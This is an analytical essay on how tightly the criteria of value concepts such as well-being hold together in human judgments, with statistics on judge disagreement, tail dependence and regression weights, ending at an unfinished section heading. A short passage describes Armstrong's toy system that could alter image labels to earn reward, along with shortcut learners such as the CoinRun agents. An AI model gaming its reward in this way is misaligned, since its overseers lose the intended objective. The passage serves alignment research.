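# Measuring How Tightly the Criteria of a Value Concept Hold Together in Human Judgments

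## Value concepts and the criteria behind them

Value concepts, such as well-being, personhood and harm, are concepts people use to say what matters or how to treat something. People usually apply them based on several features that tend to occur together. For example, someone whose life is going well tends to rate it highly and to enjoy most days, so in ordinary life nobody has to decide which of the two well-being consists in. New technology can separate such features, as can an AI system that optimizes strongly for one and ignores the other. Earlier judgments may then not settle what the concept covers, and people who had always agreed on how to apply it may disagree. Estimating in advance which concepts are vulnerable to this requires a few distinctions, most of which predate AI.

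### Criteria and cues

In *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices*, the philosopher Lars Hertzberg uses football to explain a distinction between criteria and cues that runs through Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. A criterion is a feature that itself counts towards applying a concept. For a goal, it is the ball passing the goal line while in play. A cue, which Wittgenstein called a "symptom", is only evidence that the criterion is met. Somebody outside the stadium can tell from a sudden roar that the home team has scored, but the roar stops mattering to anyone who already knows whether the ball went in.

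Goal is a single-criterion concept, meaning that one feature decides whether something is a goal, however many cues point to that feature. Strength is a cluster concept, with several criteria that each count but none of which is necessary. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Scott Alexander (2018) points out that the word "strength" covers grip strength, arm strength, leg strength and more, and that these go together so reliably that one word is usually enough. A heavyweight boxer, for example, beats a frail eighty-year-old on all of them. But if we compare the boxer with another very strong person, one may have stronger arms and the other a stronger grip, and the meaning of "stronger" doesn't settle which counts for more.

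The classical theory of concepts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes it, holds that a concept consists of simpler concepts that give necessary and sufficient conditions for falling under it. A bachelor, for example, is an unmarried man. The two conditions don't form a cluster, because a bachelor has to meet both, so a married man is clearly not a bachelor. Classical theorists long expected goodness, freedom and justice to have the same sort of definition. If they were right, the definitions would settle most hard cases, but the theory has faced considerable criticism for decades in both philosophy and psychology.

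People also may not be able to report their criteria when asked. Hertzberg notes that people who use a word often take its criteria for granted, and may have to reflect to notice what those criteria are. So a survey that asked people to define well-being might reveal little about how they judge it.

### Death as a split case

A split case is a real or invented case in which only some of the criteria that usually occur together are met. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives death as a real example. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. This was clear and easy to measure, and it meant that the person never responded again and the brain began to decay. Then medicine advanced until a patient whose heart had stopped could be walking the next day. An AI police officer trained on the old definition would arrest heart transplant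 surgeons for murder. People now define death by the brain, and that definition will also have to change if somebody learns to rebuild brains.

Hertzberg describes the same case differently. On this account, the heartbeat was the criterion of death, stillness and unresponsiveness were cues, and the criterion later changed, at least in the law of some countries. Franklin and colleagues treat the heartbeat as a convenient member of a bundle. Nineteenth-century usage seems unlikely to settle which description is right, since both give the same result for practically every body a doctor of the time would have examined.

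When all the features of a case favor the same judgment, people's judgments look the same whether a given feature is the only criterion, one of several, or merely a cue. Distinguishing these possibilities requires split cases, in which the features favor different judgments, so experimenters construct them deliberately.

### Finland, Costa Rica and Indonesia

Well-being has at least two criteria that surveys measure separately. To measure the first, life evaluation, interviewers ask people to picture a ladder numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to say which step they stand on. To measure the second, positive emotion, they ask yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether the person felt enjoyment during a lot of it. The Gallup World Poll includes both measures and supplies the data for the annual World Happiness Report.

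Alexander noticed in 2018 that which countries rank as happiest depends on the question asked. Scandinavian countries came first on life evaluation, and Latin American countries on positive emotion. Australia looked good when the question was about depression, and African countries did when it was about meaning. Alexander thinks it would go too far to give up on the concept of happiness because of this, since everybody can say whether a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner with chronic pain.

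Suppose a child learns the word "happy" from cases like those. Her father calls the millionaire happy, her mother calls the prisoner sad, and after enough repetitions she has the concept. The lessons don't determine whether she has learned that happiness is a high life evaluation or a lot of positive emotion, because every case fits both. If she is then shown a Finn with a high life evaluation but little positive emotion, and a Costa Rican with a lot of positive emotion but a low life evaluation, she will still have an opinion about who is happy, probably because of some accident of how she started out.

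Another child taught the same lessons may have the opposite opinion. Alexander imagines two such people with private scales of happiness. One puts Finland at 5 and Costa Rica at 4, while the other puts Costa Rica at 5 and Finland at 4.5. Both rank Costa Rica above North Korea without hesitating. They might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never discover that they hold slightly different concepts.

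People agree so much because when one case beats another on both criteria, everyone who gives each criterion some weight ranks the two cases the same way. The weights affect the ranking only when each case is better on one criterion. Alexander argues that counting both criteria equally would be the objectively correct compromise only if both were objectively quantifiable and exactly equal in importance, and the two people disagree about their importance.

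The countries' positions have changed since 2018. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, report that Costa Rica has climbed to fourth on life evaluation, the highest place any Latin American country has reached. Its average is 7.439, compared with Finland's 7.764. Six of the top ten countries for positive emotion are still Latin American, but Finland and Costa Rica no longer show the sharpest contrast between the two measures. In the 2024 figures from Gallup's *What Is the World's Emotional Temperature?*, the five countries where the most people reported enjoyment differ very widely in life evaluation.

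| Country | Felt enjoyment the day before | Life evaluation, 2023–2025 | Rank on life evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 93% | 7.539 | 3 |
| Paraguay | 92% | 6.198 | 57 |
| Indonesia | 91% | 5.617 | 87 |
| Mexico | 90% | 6.972 | 12 |
| Guatemala | 88% | 6.533 | 42 |

Finland is not among them, so Finland against Indonesia is a split case. Finland is more than two ladder points ahead, while Indonesia is ahead on enjoyment. Denmark against Indonesia is not a split case, because Denmark is far ahead on the ladder and roughly level on enjoyment (the sampling error is between two and five percentage points). Anyone who counts both criteria should put Denmark first. The contrast between Nordic judgment and Latin American feeling is therefore a tendency, and Denmark is a large exception to it.

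The same survey data suggest why the two criteria diverge. Helliwell and colleagues find that, across countries and years, income per head and healthy life expectancy predict life evaluation but not positive emotion, whereas having someone to count on and feeling free to make choices predict both. On these figures, a country that grew richer while nothing else changed would tend to rise in life evaluation but not in positive emotion. Helliwell and colleagues urge caution because causation probably runs in both directions. The two criteria are still linked, since positive emotion strongly predicts life evaluation even after allowing for income, health and the other factors.

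The World Happiness Report ranks countries by life evaluation alone, on the grounds that it is more complete and more stable than reports of yesterday's feelings and varies more between countries. Those are good reasons for choosing a statistic, but they don't show that someone who rates their life highly and has joyless days is happy. Helliwell and colleagues accept that the word can refer to either an emotion or a judgment.

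A commenter on Alexander's essay suspected that the criteria may not be well-defined quantities either. There is some support for this in how Helliwell and colleagues measure positive emotion, which they compute by averaging three questions. In Gallup's figures, Denmark leads on enjoyment, Indonesia on smiling or laughing, and Senegal on learning or doing something interesting. Two criteria are convenient for an example, but the data would allow them to be split further.

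Alexander's argument is ultimately about morality. Rival moral theories agree about everyday cases (stealing from the poor is bad, giving to charity is good) but disagree about extreme ones, such as whether to convert the mass of the universe into tissue experiencing euphoria. Alexander admits that the comparison with strength starts to fail here. People with a superb grip still have pretty good arms, whereas the best possible world according to one theory may be an abomination according to another. The conflict can also occur within one person, who followed all the theories while they agreed and now finds each option repugnant for what it leaves out. A fragile concept is one whose verdicts become unstable or contested when its criteria separate. Fragility may therefore show up as disagreement between people or as one person's inability to settle on an answer.

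### What a learner takes from cases that agree

A machine learner is in much the same position as the child. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI who co-wrote *Concept Extrapolation*, describes a toy example in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. The training images show smiling people with the word "happy" on the picture and unsmiling people with the word "sad", and the system's reward depends on which label an image has. Later the system gains the ability to change the text, and can produce an unsmiling face with "happy" on it. The training data don't show whether that image deserves the reward, because expression and text always agreed in training.

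Even counting two candidates depends on how humans see the situation. Armstrong gives the example of a classifier that learns from pictures of a zero above another zero and a one above another one. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but the classifier could also sort the pictures by any single curve of any digit. According to Armstrong, the options narrow when the classifier sees further examples, even unlabelled ones, in which some features no longer appear together and others still do.

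When several criteria fit the training data equally well, a model often learns the simplest. Franklin and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained to tell wolves on snow from foxes on grass may learn to tell white from green. They also describe agents trained on CoinRun, a video game that rewards players for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right. A medical classifier that seemed to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) turned out to be detecting chest drains, which are used to treat it.

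In these cases people know the right answer. The learner relies on a cue, and more pictures of foxes in snow would help to correct it. A well-being classifier that follows the ladder and ignores enjoyment is harder to correct, because annotators, the people who label cases for training, might disagree about the Finn and the Indonesian. Averaging their labels would train the classifier on a compromise that perhaps none of them holds.

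Armstrong and co-authors use the term model splintering for this whole family of problems. Franklin and colleagues define it as what happens when the environment has changed so much that previously valid definitions and concepts no longer hold. Features that used to occur together stop doing so, and the label no longer fits well. The remedy is concept extrapolation, which carries the concept over into the changed conditions while losing as little of its meaning as possible. When the concept is a value, a goal or a reward function, they call these value splintering and value extrapolation.

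They regard the problem as close to universal because they think every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of correlated features. That seems too strong. A goal in football is not a mathematical object, but its rule leaves little room for criteria to diverge. Goal-line cameras have given referees better evidence of whether the rule is met without changing the rule itself. There would be no point in ranking concepts by how easily their criteria diverge if all of them were as vulnerable as happiness.

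In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that some concepts extend to new situations better than others. A car in a new colour is obviously still a car. Newton's concept of energy has a recognisable successor in relativity, while temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of a hot day. Moral concepts sometimes extend well too, and Armstrong's favourite example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Armstrong thinks the difficulty of extending human values to very unfamiliar futures is more an experimental question than a theoretical one.

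### Finding out in advance

A developer would want to know each concept's extrapolation risk, which is the chance that a system trained on ordinary cases applies the concept to new cases in ways people would reject, weighted by the harm. Several kinds of measurement might help estimate it. The easiest is to compute how regularly the criteria occur together in data that annotators have already labelled. Researchers can also construct split cases, which meet some criteria but not others, and see which criterion people's verdicts follow. When people disagree about the same case, the pattern of disagreement may show that they weight the criteria differently. Similarly, researchers can train several models on the same ordinary cases and look for new cases on which the models' answers differ. They can also train a probe, which is a simple classifier, on a model's internal activations to test whether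 those activations encode each criterion as a separate feature.

All of these measures draw on existing judgments and models, but the risk lies in cases that may not exist yet. It is therefore unclear whether the measures can predict which concepts will fail. A measure that could do this, applied in 1900, would have ranked death among the concepts most likely to fail and the football goal among the least likely.

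## Three meanings of coupling and how to compute them

"Tightly coupled" can mean three things when applied to the criteria of a concept. The criteria may regularly occur together in the cases people meet (correlation in the world). One person's verdicts may depend on several of the criteria (judgment weights). Or different people may give the criteria similar weights (small between-person variation). These meanings are easy to confuse because any of them can help explain the agreement we see in ordinary life.

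To keep the three meanings apart, let S be the correlation matrix, a table of the correlation between each pair of criteria, and let w and v be two people's lists of weights. If we measure each criterion in standard deviations (SD) from its average, a person with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives a life the score 0.6 × life evaluation + 0.4 × positive emotion, and ranks the life with the higher score first. Between-person variation is how much these weights differ across a population.

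A concept can score high on one of these and low on another. At a football match, the crowd's roar correlates strongly with goals, but everybody gives it a weight of zero. In a university course whose published rule counts the exam for 60% and the coursework for 40%, exam and coursework marks might hardly correlate, yet everyone who applies the rule ranks the students identically. The criteria for happiness may instead correlate strongly, while their weights differ from person to person.

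### How often two judges disagree

Suppose the criteria are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Two judges score the same cases with weights w and v. The covariance of their scores is w′Sv, and the variances are w′Sw and v′Sv (the prime turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product is a single number). Their scores therefore correlate at

r = w′Sv / √(w′Sw · v′Sv)

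Suppose we draw two cases at random and subtract the second from the first on each criterion. Each judge prefers the first case if the weighted difference is positive, so the judges disagree when their weighted differences have opposite signs. The two weighted differences also correlate at r, because subtracting independent cases doubles the covariance and both variances.

The rest is geometry. Plot the two weighted differences for many random pairs, and stretch the plot until the cloud of points is round and no direction is likelier than any other. Each judge is now an arrow pointing towards what that judge counts as better, and the cosine of the angle between the arrows is r. A judge prefers the first case whenever the difference points within 90 degrees of the arrow. If the arrows are an angle θ apart, the judges disagree only in two opposite wedges, each of angle θ. Those wedges take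 up 2θ out of the full 2π, so

probability of ranking a random pair differently = arccos(r)/π

Lindskog, McNeil and Schmock (2001), in *Kendall's Tau for Elliptical Distributions*, trace this calculation to T. J. Stieltjes in 1889 and W. F. Sheppard in 1898. They state the result in terms of Kendall's tau, which is the chance that two variables order a random pair the same way minus the chance that they order it in opposite ways. For normal variables, tau is (2/π) arcsin(r), and rearranging this gives the formula above.

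If one judge looks only at life evaluation and the other only at positive emotion, r is the correlation between the two criteria. The table shows the disagreement between these judges and between a less extreme pair, who weight the criteria 60/40 and 40/60.

| Correlation between the criteria | Judges who each use one criterion | Judges with 60/40 and 40/60 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 6% | 1% |
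| 0.9 | 14% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 13% |
| −0.5 | 67% | 21% |

Within each column, the judges' weights stay the same from the first row to the last, and only the world changes. Anyone who saw only the agreement rates might conclude that people's values had diverged.

The two columns also show that disagreement needs both a gap between the criteria and a gap between the judges. For two criteria with correlation ρ, and judges who give the first criterion weights p and q (and the second 1 − p and 1 − q), the angle between the judges satisfies

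sin θ = |p − q| · √(1 − ρ²) / (the product of the SDs of the two judges' scores)

The numerator is zero if the judges weight the criteria identically or if the criteria correlate perfectly. High agreement today could therefore come from either source, but only agreement from shared weights would persist if the criteria became less correlated.

Scott Alexander imagines two people who agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness. If each person used only one criterion, the two criteria would need a correlation of 0.999995 for them to disagree on only 0.1% of random pairs. Even for the 60/40 pair, the correlation would need to be about 0.9999. The 99.9% figure is more plausible if most questions about happiness compare people as far apart as the millionaire and the prisoner.

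When the single-criterion judges correlate at 0.9, they rarely disagree about large gaps between cases. If one judge sees a gap of 1 SD on the scale of such gaps, the other disagrees only 2% of the time. At 2 SD, the other disagrees about 1 time in 55,000. Most of the 14% therefore consists of close calls, which may not matter much. At a correlation of −0.5, the other judge disagrees more often as the case becomes clearer to the first, 72% of the time at 1 SD and 88% at 2 SD. Extrapolation risk weights errors by their harm, so the drop in correlation is worse than the rise in disagreement from 14% to 67% suggests.

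With three or more criteria, there may be no single number that describes how tightly a concept holds together. In an invented example, enjoyment and laughter correlate at 0.98, and neither correlates with life evaluation. One person weights life evaluation and enjoyment equally, and a second weights life evaluation and laughter equally. They disagree on 4.5% of random pairs. If the first person instead weights enjoyment and laughter equally and ignores life evaluation, they disagree on 25%, even though the correlations in S haven't changed. Disagreement depends on how strongly the criteria that people weight differently correlate with each other, and an average of all the correlations in S would miss that.

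The formula also applies to one person who hesitates between two sets of weights. It then gives the chance that the person would reverse a ranking by switching from one set to the other.

This approach assumes that people add criteria up. If someone won't call a life "happy" when it falls below a minimum on either criterion, the weight they give one criterion depends on the level of the other, so no single list w describes their weights. Any method for estimating weights from data has to allow for this.

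### Why the top of one list is rarely the top of the other

So far the pairs have been random, but an optimising system searches for the best cases. The best cases by one criterion are often not the best by another, even when the correlation is high. Gregory Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, gives the example of tennis, in which the players with the fastest serves on record were not the best players of their time. Lewis thinks this pattern would appear even if pushing one quality too far did no harm, although he thinks such trade-offs are common. For example, a player who works obsessively on the serve may neglect everything else.

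Lewis's toy model makes wealth the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, two independent traits that count equally. Suppose 10 people are 4 SD above average in intelligence. They are probably about average in conscientiousness, and the group is too small for us to expect even one of them to be 2 SD above average in it. But for every 10 people at +4 SD in intelligence, there are around 500 at +3 SD. About 2.3% of a normal population is more than 2 SD above average, so about 11 of the 500 should be that conscientious. Their totals are at least 5, compared with roughly 4 for a typical member of the more intelligent group. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger group, even though the model has no penalty for being too intelligent.

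The same thing happens with any two correlated variables. At a correlation of 0.5, someone 4 SD above average on one variable is expected to be only 2 SD above average on the other. (Lewis calls the 0.5 an R-square, but the calculation treats it as a correlation, and the R-square would be 0.25.) The expected shortfall grows in proportion to the person's distance from the average on the first variable. At a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.1 SD for someone 1 SD above average in life evaluation and 0.4 SD for someone 4 SD above.

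In simulations reported in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the same case has a 50% chance of ranking highest on both criteria when their correlation is about 0.78 with 10 cases, or 0.91 with 100. For any fixed correlation below 1, the chance falls towards zero as the number of cases grows. A system that searches a million options for the one with the highest life evaluation is therefore unlikely to find the one with the most positive emotion.

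*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* warns against inferring that one trait doesn't matter to another because different people come top on each. This happens even at a correlation of 0.9999 if the list is long enough, and the winner on one criterion usually still does very well on the other. Lewis similarly notes that a man of 6′11″ is still likely to be better at basketball than one of 6′4″. If the criteria of well-being behaved like this, maximising one would give us lives that were good, though not perfect, on the other.

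Judges disagree more often about cases that were selected for scoring well overall. Suppose a system keeps the 1% of cases with the highest total across two criteria. If the criteria correlate at 0.5 among all cases, they correlate at about −0.55 among the cases it keeps. A case needs a high total to be kept, so kept cases that are weaker on one criterion tend to be stronger on the other (Berkson's paradox). Two judges who each use a different criterion disagree on a third of random pairs from all cases, but on about 70% of pairs from the selected group. If the correlation starts at 0.9, selection raises their disagreement from 14% to nearly half. This happens even though the judges' values and the process that produces the cases stay the same. Still, all of the selected cases are good by ordinary standards, and the judges disagree over which is best.

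### Tail dependence

Everything so far has relied on normal distributions. Without that assumption, we need to measure how the criteria behave together at the extremes. Tail dependence is the probability that one criterion is extreme given that the other is, in the limit as "extreme" narrows from the top 1% to the top 0.1% and beyond. A value of 0.6 means that, even far into the tail, about 60% of the cases that are extreme on one criterion are equally extreme on the other. When tail dependence is zero, that share falls toward zero as the cutoff rises.

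For normal variables, tail dependence is zero at any correlation below 1. M. Sibuya proved this in 1960, as *Asymptotic independence in more than two dimensions and its implications on risk* (Das and Fasen-Hartmann, 2025) recounts. But the chance that a case extreme on one criterion is equally extreme on the other approaches zero very slowly. At a correlation of 0.9, a case in the top 1% on one criterion has a 54% chance of being in the top 1% on the other. For the top 0.1% the chance is 44%, and even for the top millionth it is about 25%. Zero tail dependence also rules out only equal extremeness in the limit. Das and Fasen-Hartmann point out that the chance of the second variable reaching a somewhat lower level, such as 0.9 times as many SDs when the correlation is 0.9, need not vanish.

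Other distributions have the same correlation and behave differently. One is Student's t distribution, which we can produce by taking normal variables and multiplying them all by the same random factor. When the factor happens to be large, it tends to push every variable far from its average at once. In well-being, a bereavement or a recovery from a long illness might have an effect like this on both criteria. A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes how the variables' ranks go together, leaving aside the shape of each variable on its own. For a t copula with ν degrees of freedom, where a lower ν means heavier tails, tail dependence is

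λ = 2 · T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

where T is the cumulative distribution function of a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With 4 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.9, this is about 0.63. With a correlation of 0 it is still about 0.08, so variables that don't correlate at all can be extreme together more often than normal variables that correlate at 0.9, if we go far enough out.

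In *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010), Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann call linear correlation a natural measure of dependence for elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipses. These include the normal and t distributions. But even within this family, correlation alone doesn't determine tail dependence, the tendency of extreme values to occur together. *Multivariate Extremes, Aggregation and Dependence in Elliptical Distributions* (Hult and Lindskog, 2002) shows that tail dependence also depends on how heavy the tails are.

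Kendall's tau, by contrast, depends on the correlation alone, because Lindskog and colleagues prove that the arcsine formula holds for practically the whole elliptical family. Suppose the criteria of well-being correlate at 0.9 in two worlds, but follow a normal distribution in one and a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom in the other. Judges who each use one criterion disagree about 14% of random pairs in both worlds, so a researcher who measured only the correlation and this everyday disagreement could not tell the worlds apart. They differ at the far extremes, where a case that is extreme on one criterion is usually also extreme on the other under the t distribution, but almost never under the normal.

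Measuring the extremes directly is possible in principle but requires a very large sample. Only ten of 10,000 cases are in the top 0.1% on a given criterion, far too few to distinguish a 44% chance from a 63% chance. The survey scales for well-being are also capped (the ladder stops at 10), so people with quite different lives may share the top score. Any estimate of tail dependence would then depend largely on an assumption about how those people would have answered on a longer ladder.

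### When the causal link breaks

Extreme cases come from the same process as ordinary ones, so we can learn at least something about them from ordinary data. But a new technology may change that process.

Suppose someone invents a safe implant that raises positive emotion by 2 SD and does nothing else. Until now, people have mostly gained positive emotion in ways that also improved how they rated their lives, such as having someone to count on. With the implant, someone who was average on both criteria moves to 2 SD above average in positive emotion but stays average in life evaluation.

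Neither value is extreme, but the combination is new. About one person in 44 already had at least that much positive emotion. If the criteria were jointly normal and correlated at 0.9, only about one in 55,000 of those people would have had a below-average life evaluation. Suppose one judge uses only positive emotion and another uses only life evaluation. They disagree about 42% of pairs in which a random person with the implant is compared with a random person without it. Before anyone had the implant, they disagreed about 14% of random pairs.

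A researcher could not have predicted this from any statistic of how the criteria occurred together in past cases, because two different explanations of the 0.9 correlation can produce exactly the same joint distribution. Good circumstances may cause both positive emotion and high life evaluation, with neither affecting the other, or positive emotion may itself lead people to rate their lives more highly. The correlation, tail dependence and disagreement between judges can be identical in both cases, but the implant's effects would differ. If positive emotion is the cause, raising it by 2 SD should raise life evaluation by about 1.8 SD, so the criteria would still occur together. If circumstances cause both, life evaluation would not change.

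A larger sample of past cases wouldn't help. An experiment might help if researchers gave the implant (or something milder that works in the same way) to some participants and asked all participants where they stood on the ladder. Knowing the mechanism might also help. In hospital records from 1900, the correlation between stopped hearts and dying brains would have been close to perfect, because the brain needs blood and only the heart could supply it. A doctor who knew this could have guessed that a machine able to pump blood would keep the brain alive after the heart stopped, even though the records contained no evidence of such a machine.

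## Correlations among criteria in labelled data

The easiest way to look for fragile concepts is to use cases that people have already labelled. Researchers calculate how strongly the candidate criteria correlate in those cases and estimate how much each criterion contributed to the labels.

### The procedure

Researchers first list candidate criteria, the step that leaves the most to their discretion. In *The scales of general well-being (SGWB)*, Longo, Coyne and Joseph (2017) compared six accounts of well-being that together named 49 components. They settled on fourteen, including vitality, optimism, purpose and connection. They left out negative emotion, partly because it overlaps so much with depression and anxiety, though another team could reasonably have kept it.

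Next, the researchers score every case on each criterion. A case may be a person who has answered a questionnaire, or a written description of a life that annotators have read. The researchers compute the correlation matrix from these scores, then use factor analysis to look for a few underlying variables (factors) that could account for the correlations. If cases that score high on one criterion nearly always score high on the others, a single factor will account for most of the variation.

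The last step is to regress the label on the criteria. For well-being with two criteria, the equation is

label = a + b₁ × life evaluation + b₂ × positive emotion + error

Regression finds the values of a, b₁ and b₂ that minimize the sum of squared errors over all the cases, and b₁ and b₂ are the estimated judgment weights. Running a separate regression for each annotator is best, because a pooled regression could give equal weights for a group in which half the people care only about life evaluation and the other half only about positive emotion. Adding a product term (life evaluation × positive emotion) can help detect people who won't call a life happy if either criterion falls too low.

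### Judgment analysis

The regression step comes from judgment analysis, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. He thought of the features people perceive as a lens through which they infer something they can't observe. *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist who guesses a skyscraper's height by counting its floors.

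Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond extended the idea to clinical judgment in 1955. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe an early study in which ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from inkblot tests. The researchers fitted a regression to each clinician's estimates for 39 patients and used it to predict that clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between predicted and actual estimates was 0.85. The regressions also showed that the clinicians relied on different features of the tests, and that some relied on features that did not predict intelligence.

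Those patients had IQ scores to compare the estimates with. Happiness has no agreed score, but judgment analysts often model judges without one. In one such study, 81 British judges decided whether to grant bail in 41 invented cases, which varied in nine features such as the seriousness of the offence. Seven cases were duplicates, so the researchers could check each judge's consistency.

Dhami and Mumpower report that people in these studies typically rely on about three features and are poor at stating their own weights, though better at recognising them in a list of several people's weights. That is a reason to estimate weights from labels rather than ask annotators for them.

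Judgment analysts call every feature a cue, whether it is a criterion, which counts in itself, or only evidence of one. A feature's regression weight doesn't show which of the two it is. Suppose income predicts an annotator's labels. If its weight disappears once the regression includes life evaluation and positive emotion, income was probably only evidence of a criterion. If the weight remains, income may be a criterion for that annotator, or it may be evidence of a criterion the researchers left out.

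Some psychologists doubt that people weigh features and add them up. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed that people often decide using only the most informative feature that differs between the options. But in experiments that Scholten and colleagues review, most participants did this only under special conditions, such as when looking up each feature had a cost. Otherwise most of them weighed and added, so the regression is a reasonable starting point.

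### One kind of well-being or several

Psychologists have computed the correlation matrix for well-being many times. *Revisiting the Empirical Distinction Between Hedonic and Eudaimonic Aspects of Well-Being* (Joshanloo, 2015) analysed survey data from 3,986 American adults and found a correlation of 0.56 between life satisfaction and positive emotion. *Measuring well-being* (Goodman, Disabato and colleagues, 2017) found a correlation of 0.75 between the same two measures among 517 American adults who answered online.

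Part of the gap comes from measurement error, which pulls correlations towards zero. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. The life satisfaction scale in Joshanloo's data had a reliability of only 0.65. After correction, the two figures are 0.73 and 0.82. *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being* (Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2021) made the same kind of correction in three online samples and found a correlation of 0.79. Its emotion scale also counted the absence of negative feelings.

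The best-known figure from Goodman and colleagues is much higher, at 0.98, but it is the correlation between two whole models of well-being. One is subjective well-being, which consists of life satisfaction, positive emotion and a lack of negative emotion. The other is PERMA, the psychologist Martin Seligman's list of positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Both criteria in the running example belong to subjective well-being, so 0.98 is not the correlation between them.

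It is also a latent correlation, meaning an estimated correlation between factors that nobody measures directly. One factor represents what the three subjective well-being scales have in common, and the other represents what the five PERMA scales have in common. Because these factors exclude random error and anything specific to a single scale, they can be almost identical while the scales themselves differ a good deal. Life satisfaction and engagement correlated at only 0.38 in this sample, and the average for all pairs of scales was 0.61. If we standardise the scales and add up each set, Goodman and colleagues' correlations imply that the two totals correlate at about 0.84.

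Joshanloo objects to the method behind figures like 0.98. Researchers using confirmatory factor analysis usually assign each scale to one factor in advance. If a scale reflects both factors, the model can account for the overlap only by raising the correlation between the factors. Self-acceptance, for instance, seems to reflect both feeling good and functioning well. When Joshanloo switched to an exploratory model, which lets every scale reflect every factor, the correlation between feeling good and psychological functioning fell from 0.82 to 0.60.

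Goodman and colleagues also fitted an exploratory model to their data. Its two factors correlated at 0.85 and didn't match either theory. Relationships grouped with subjective well-being, while engagement, meaning and accomplishment formed the second factor. They argue that both methods have weaknesses, which seems right. An exploratory model can be rotated in many ways that fit the data equally well but give different correlations between the factors, so the 0.60 depends partly on the choice of rotation.

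Seligman (2018), in *PERMA and the building blocks of well-being*, accepts the 0.98 correlation but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. He argues that PERMA was meant only to list the components of well-being, not to be a rival kind of well-being. A baseball pitcher with a strong arm will tend to have both a good fastball and a good curveball, but a coach still needs to know which one to work on. Replication Index's *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* (2025) goes further and argues that life satisfaction and emotion reflect different conceptions of well-being.

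Three of the researchers behind the 0.98 figure, Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan (2025), now defend a hierarchy. *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)* puts one general factor at the top and increasingly specific components below it, and treats no level as the correct one. This removes much of the dispute. Studies do keep finding the general factor, including Khanna, Black and colleagues' (2024) *Conceptualising and Measuring Adolescents’ Hedonic and Eudemonic Wellbeing*, which analysed a sample of 37,630 English adolescents.

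However, a dominant general factor doesn't make the components interchangeable. Margolis and colleagues measured five types of well-being, and one underlying dimension accounted for about 72% of the variation among them. Yet open-mindedness correlated at 0.45 with eudaimonia (roughly, realising one's potential) and at only 0.07 with life satisfaction. Goodman and colleagues found much smaller differences between their two models' correlations with 24 character strengths, but each model already combined several components.

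### Why a high correlation hides the weights

To estimate the weight of positive emotion, a regression needs lives that differ in positive emotion without differing equally in life evaluation. The more strongly the two correlate, the fewer such lives there are. Let R² be the share of one predictor's variance that the other predictors account for. The variance of its estimated weight is then

1/(1 − R²)

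times what it would be if the predictors didn't correlate. Statisticians call this the variance inflation factor. With two predictors, R² is the square of their correlation.

Suppose an annotator labels 100 lives, giving life evaluation a true weight of 0.6 and positive emotion a true weight of 0.4, with random error that has a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows how precisely a regression would estimate the 0.6 weight.

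| Observed correlation between the criteria | Variance inflation | Range containing 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| 0.56 | 1.5 | 0.48 to 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| 0.84 | 3.4 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| 0.98 | 25 | 0.11 to 1.09 |

At a correlation of 0.98, the researcher can't tell whether this annotator cares mostly about life evaluation or hardly cares about it. The sum of the two weights is still easy to estimate, with a standard error of about 0.05, so the labels do show that the annotator cares about the pair. Estimating how the weight divides between the two criteria as precisely as if they were uncorrelated would take about 2,500 lives instead of 100.

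Testing the regression on more ordinary cases wouldn't reveal the problem. When two criteria correlate at 0.98, scores from someone who weights them 60/40 and someone who weights them 40/60 correlate at 0.999, so either set of weights predicts the other person's labels almost perfectly. A model trained on the labels could also fit them with either set. Similarly, Dhami and Mumpower note that judges in the clinical research could match the best available model without sharing its weights if the features correlated strongly.

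The 25-fold variance inflation applies only when two observed predictors correlate at 0.98, so it should not be applied to Goodman and colleagues' latent correlation. The observed correlations between the two criteria of well-being, 0.56 and 0.75, give variance inflation factors of 1.5 and 2.3. At these levels, a researcher with a few hundred labels from one annotator could estimate that annotator's weights quite well.

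The researcher's choice of statistic also matters. For the 60/40 annotator, leaving random error aside, the simple correlation between the label and positive emotion would be 0.99 if the criteria correlated at 0.98, and 0.55 if they didn't correlate at all. The annotator's values are the same in both cases. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) recommends the raw regression weight, which is the expected change in the label for each one-unit change in a feature. Fourteen people judged cases under three different patterns of correlation between features. Their raw weights didn't change significantly, while simple correlations and standardised weights did. With only fourteen people, the study could have missed a change in the raw weights, but the result fits the idea that a person's weights can stay the same when the correlations between features change.

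### Surveys of lives are not surveys of judgments

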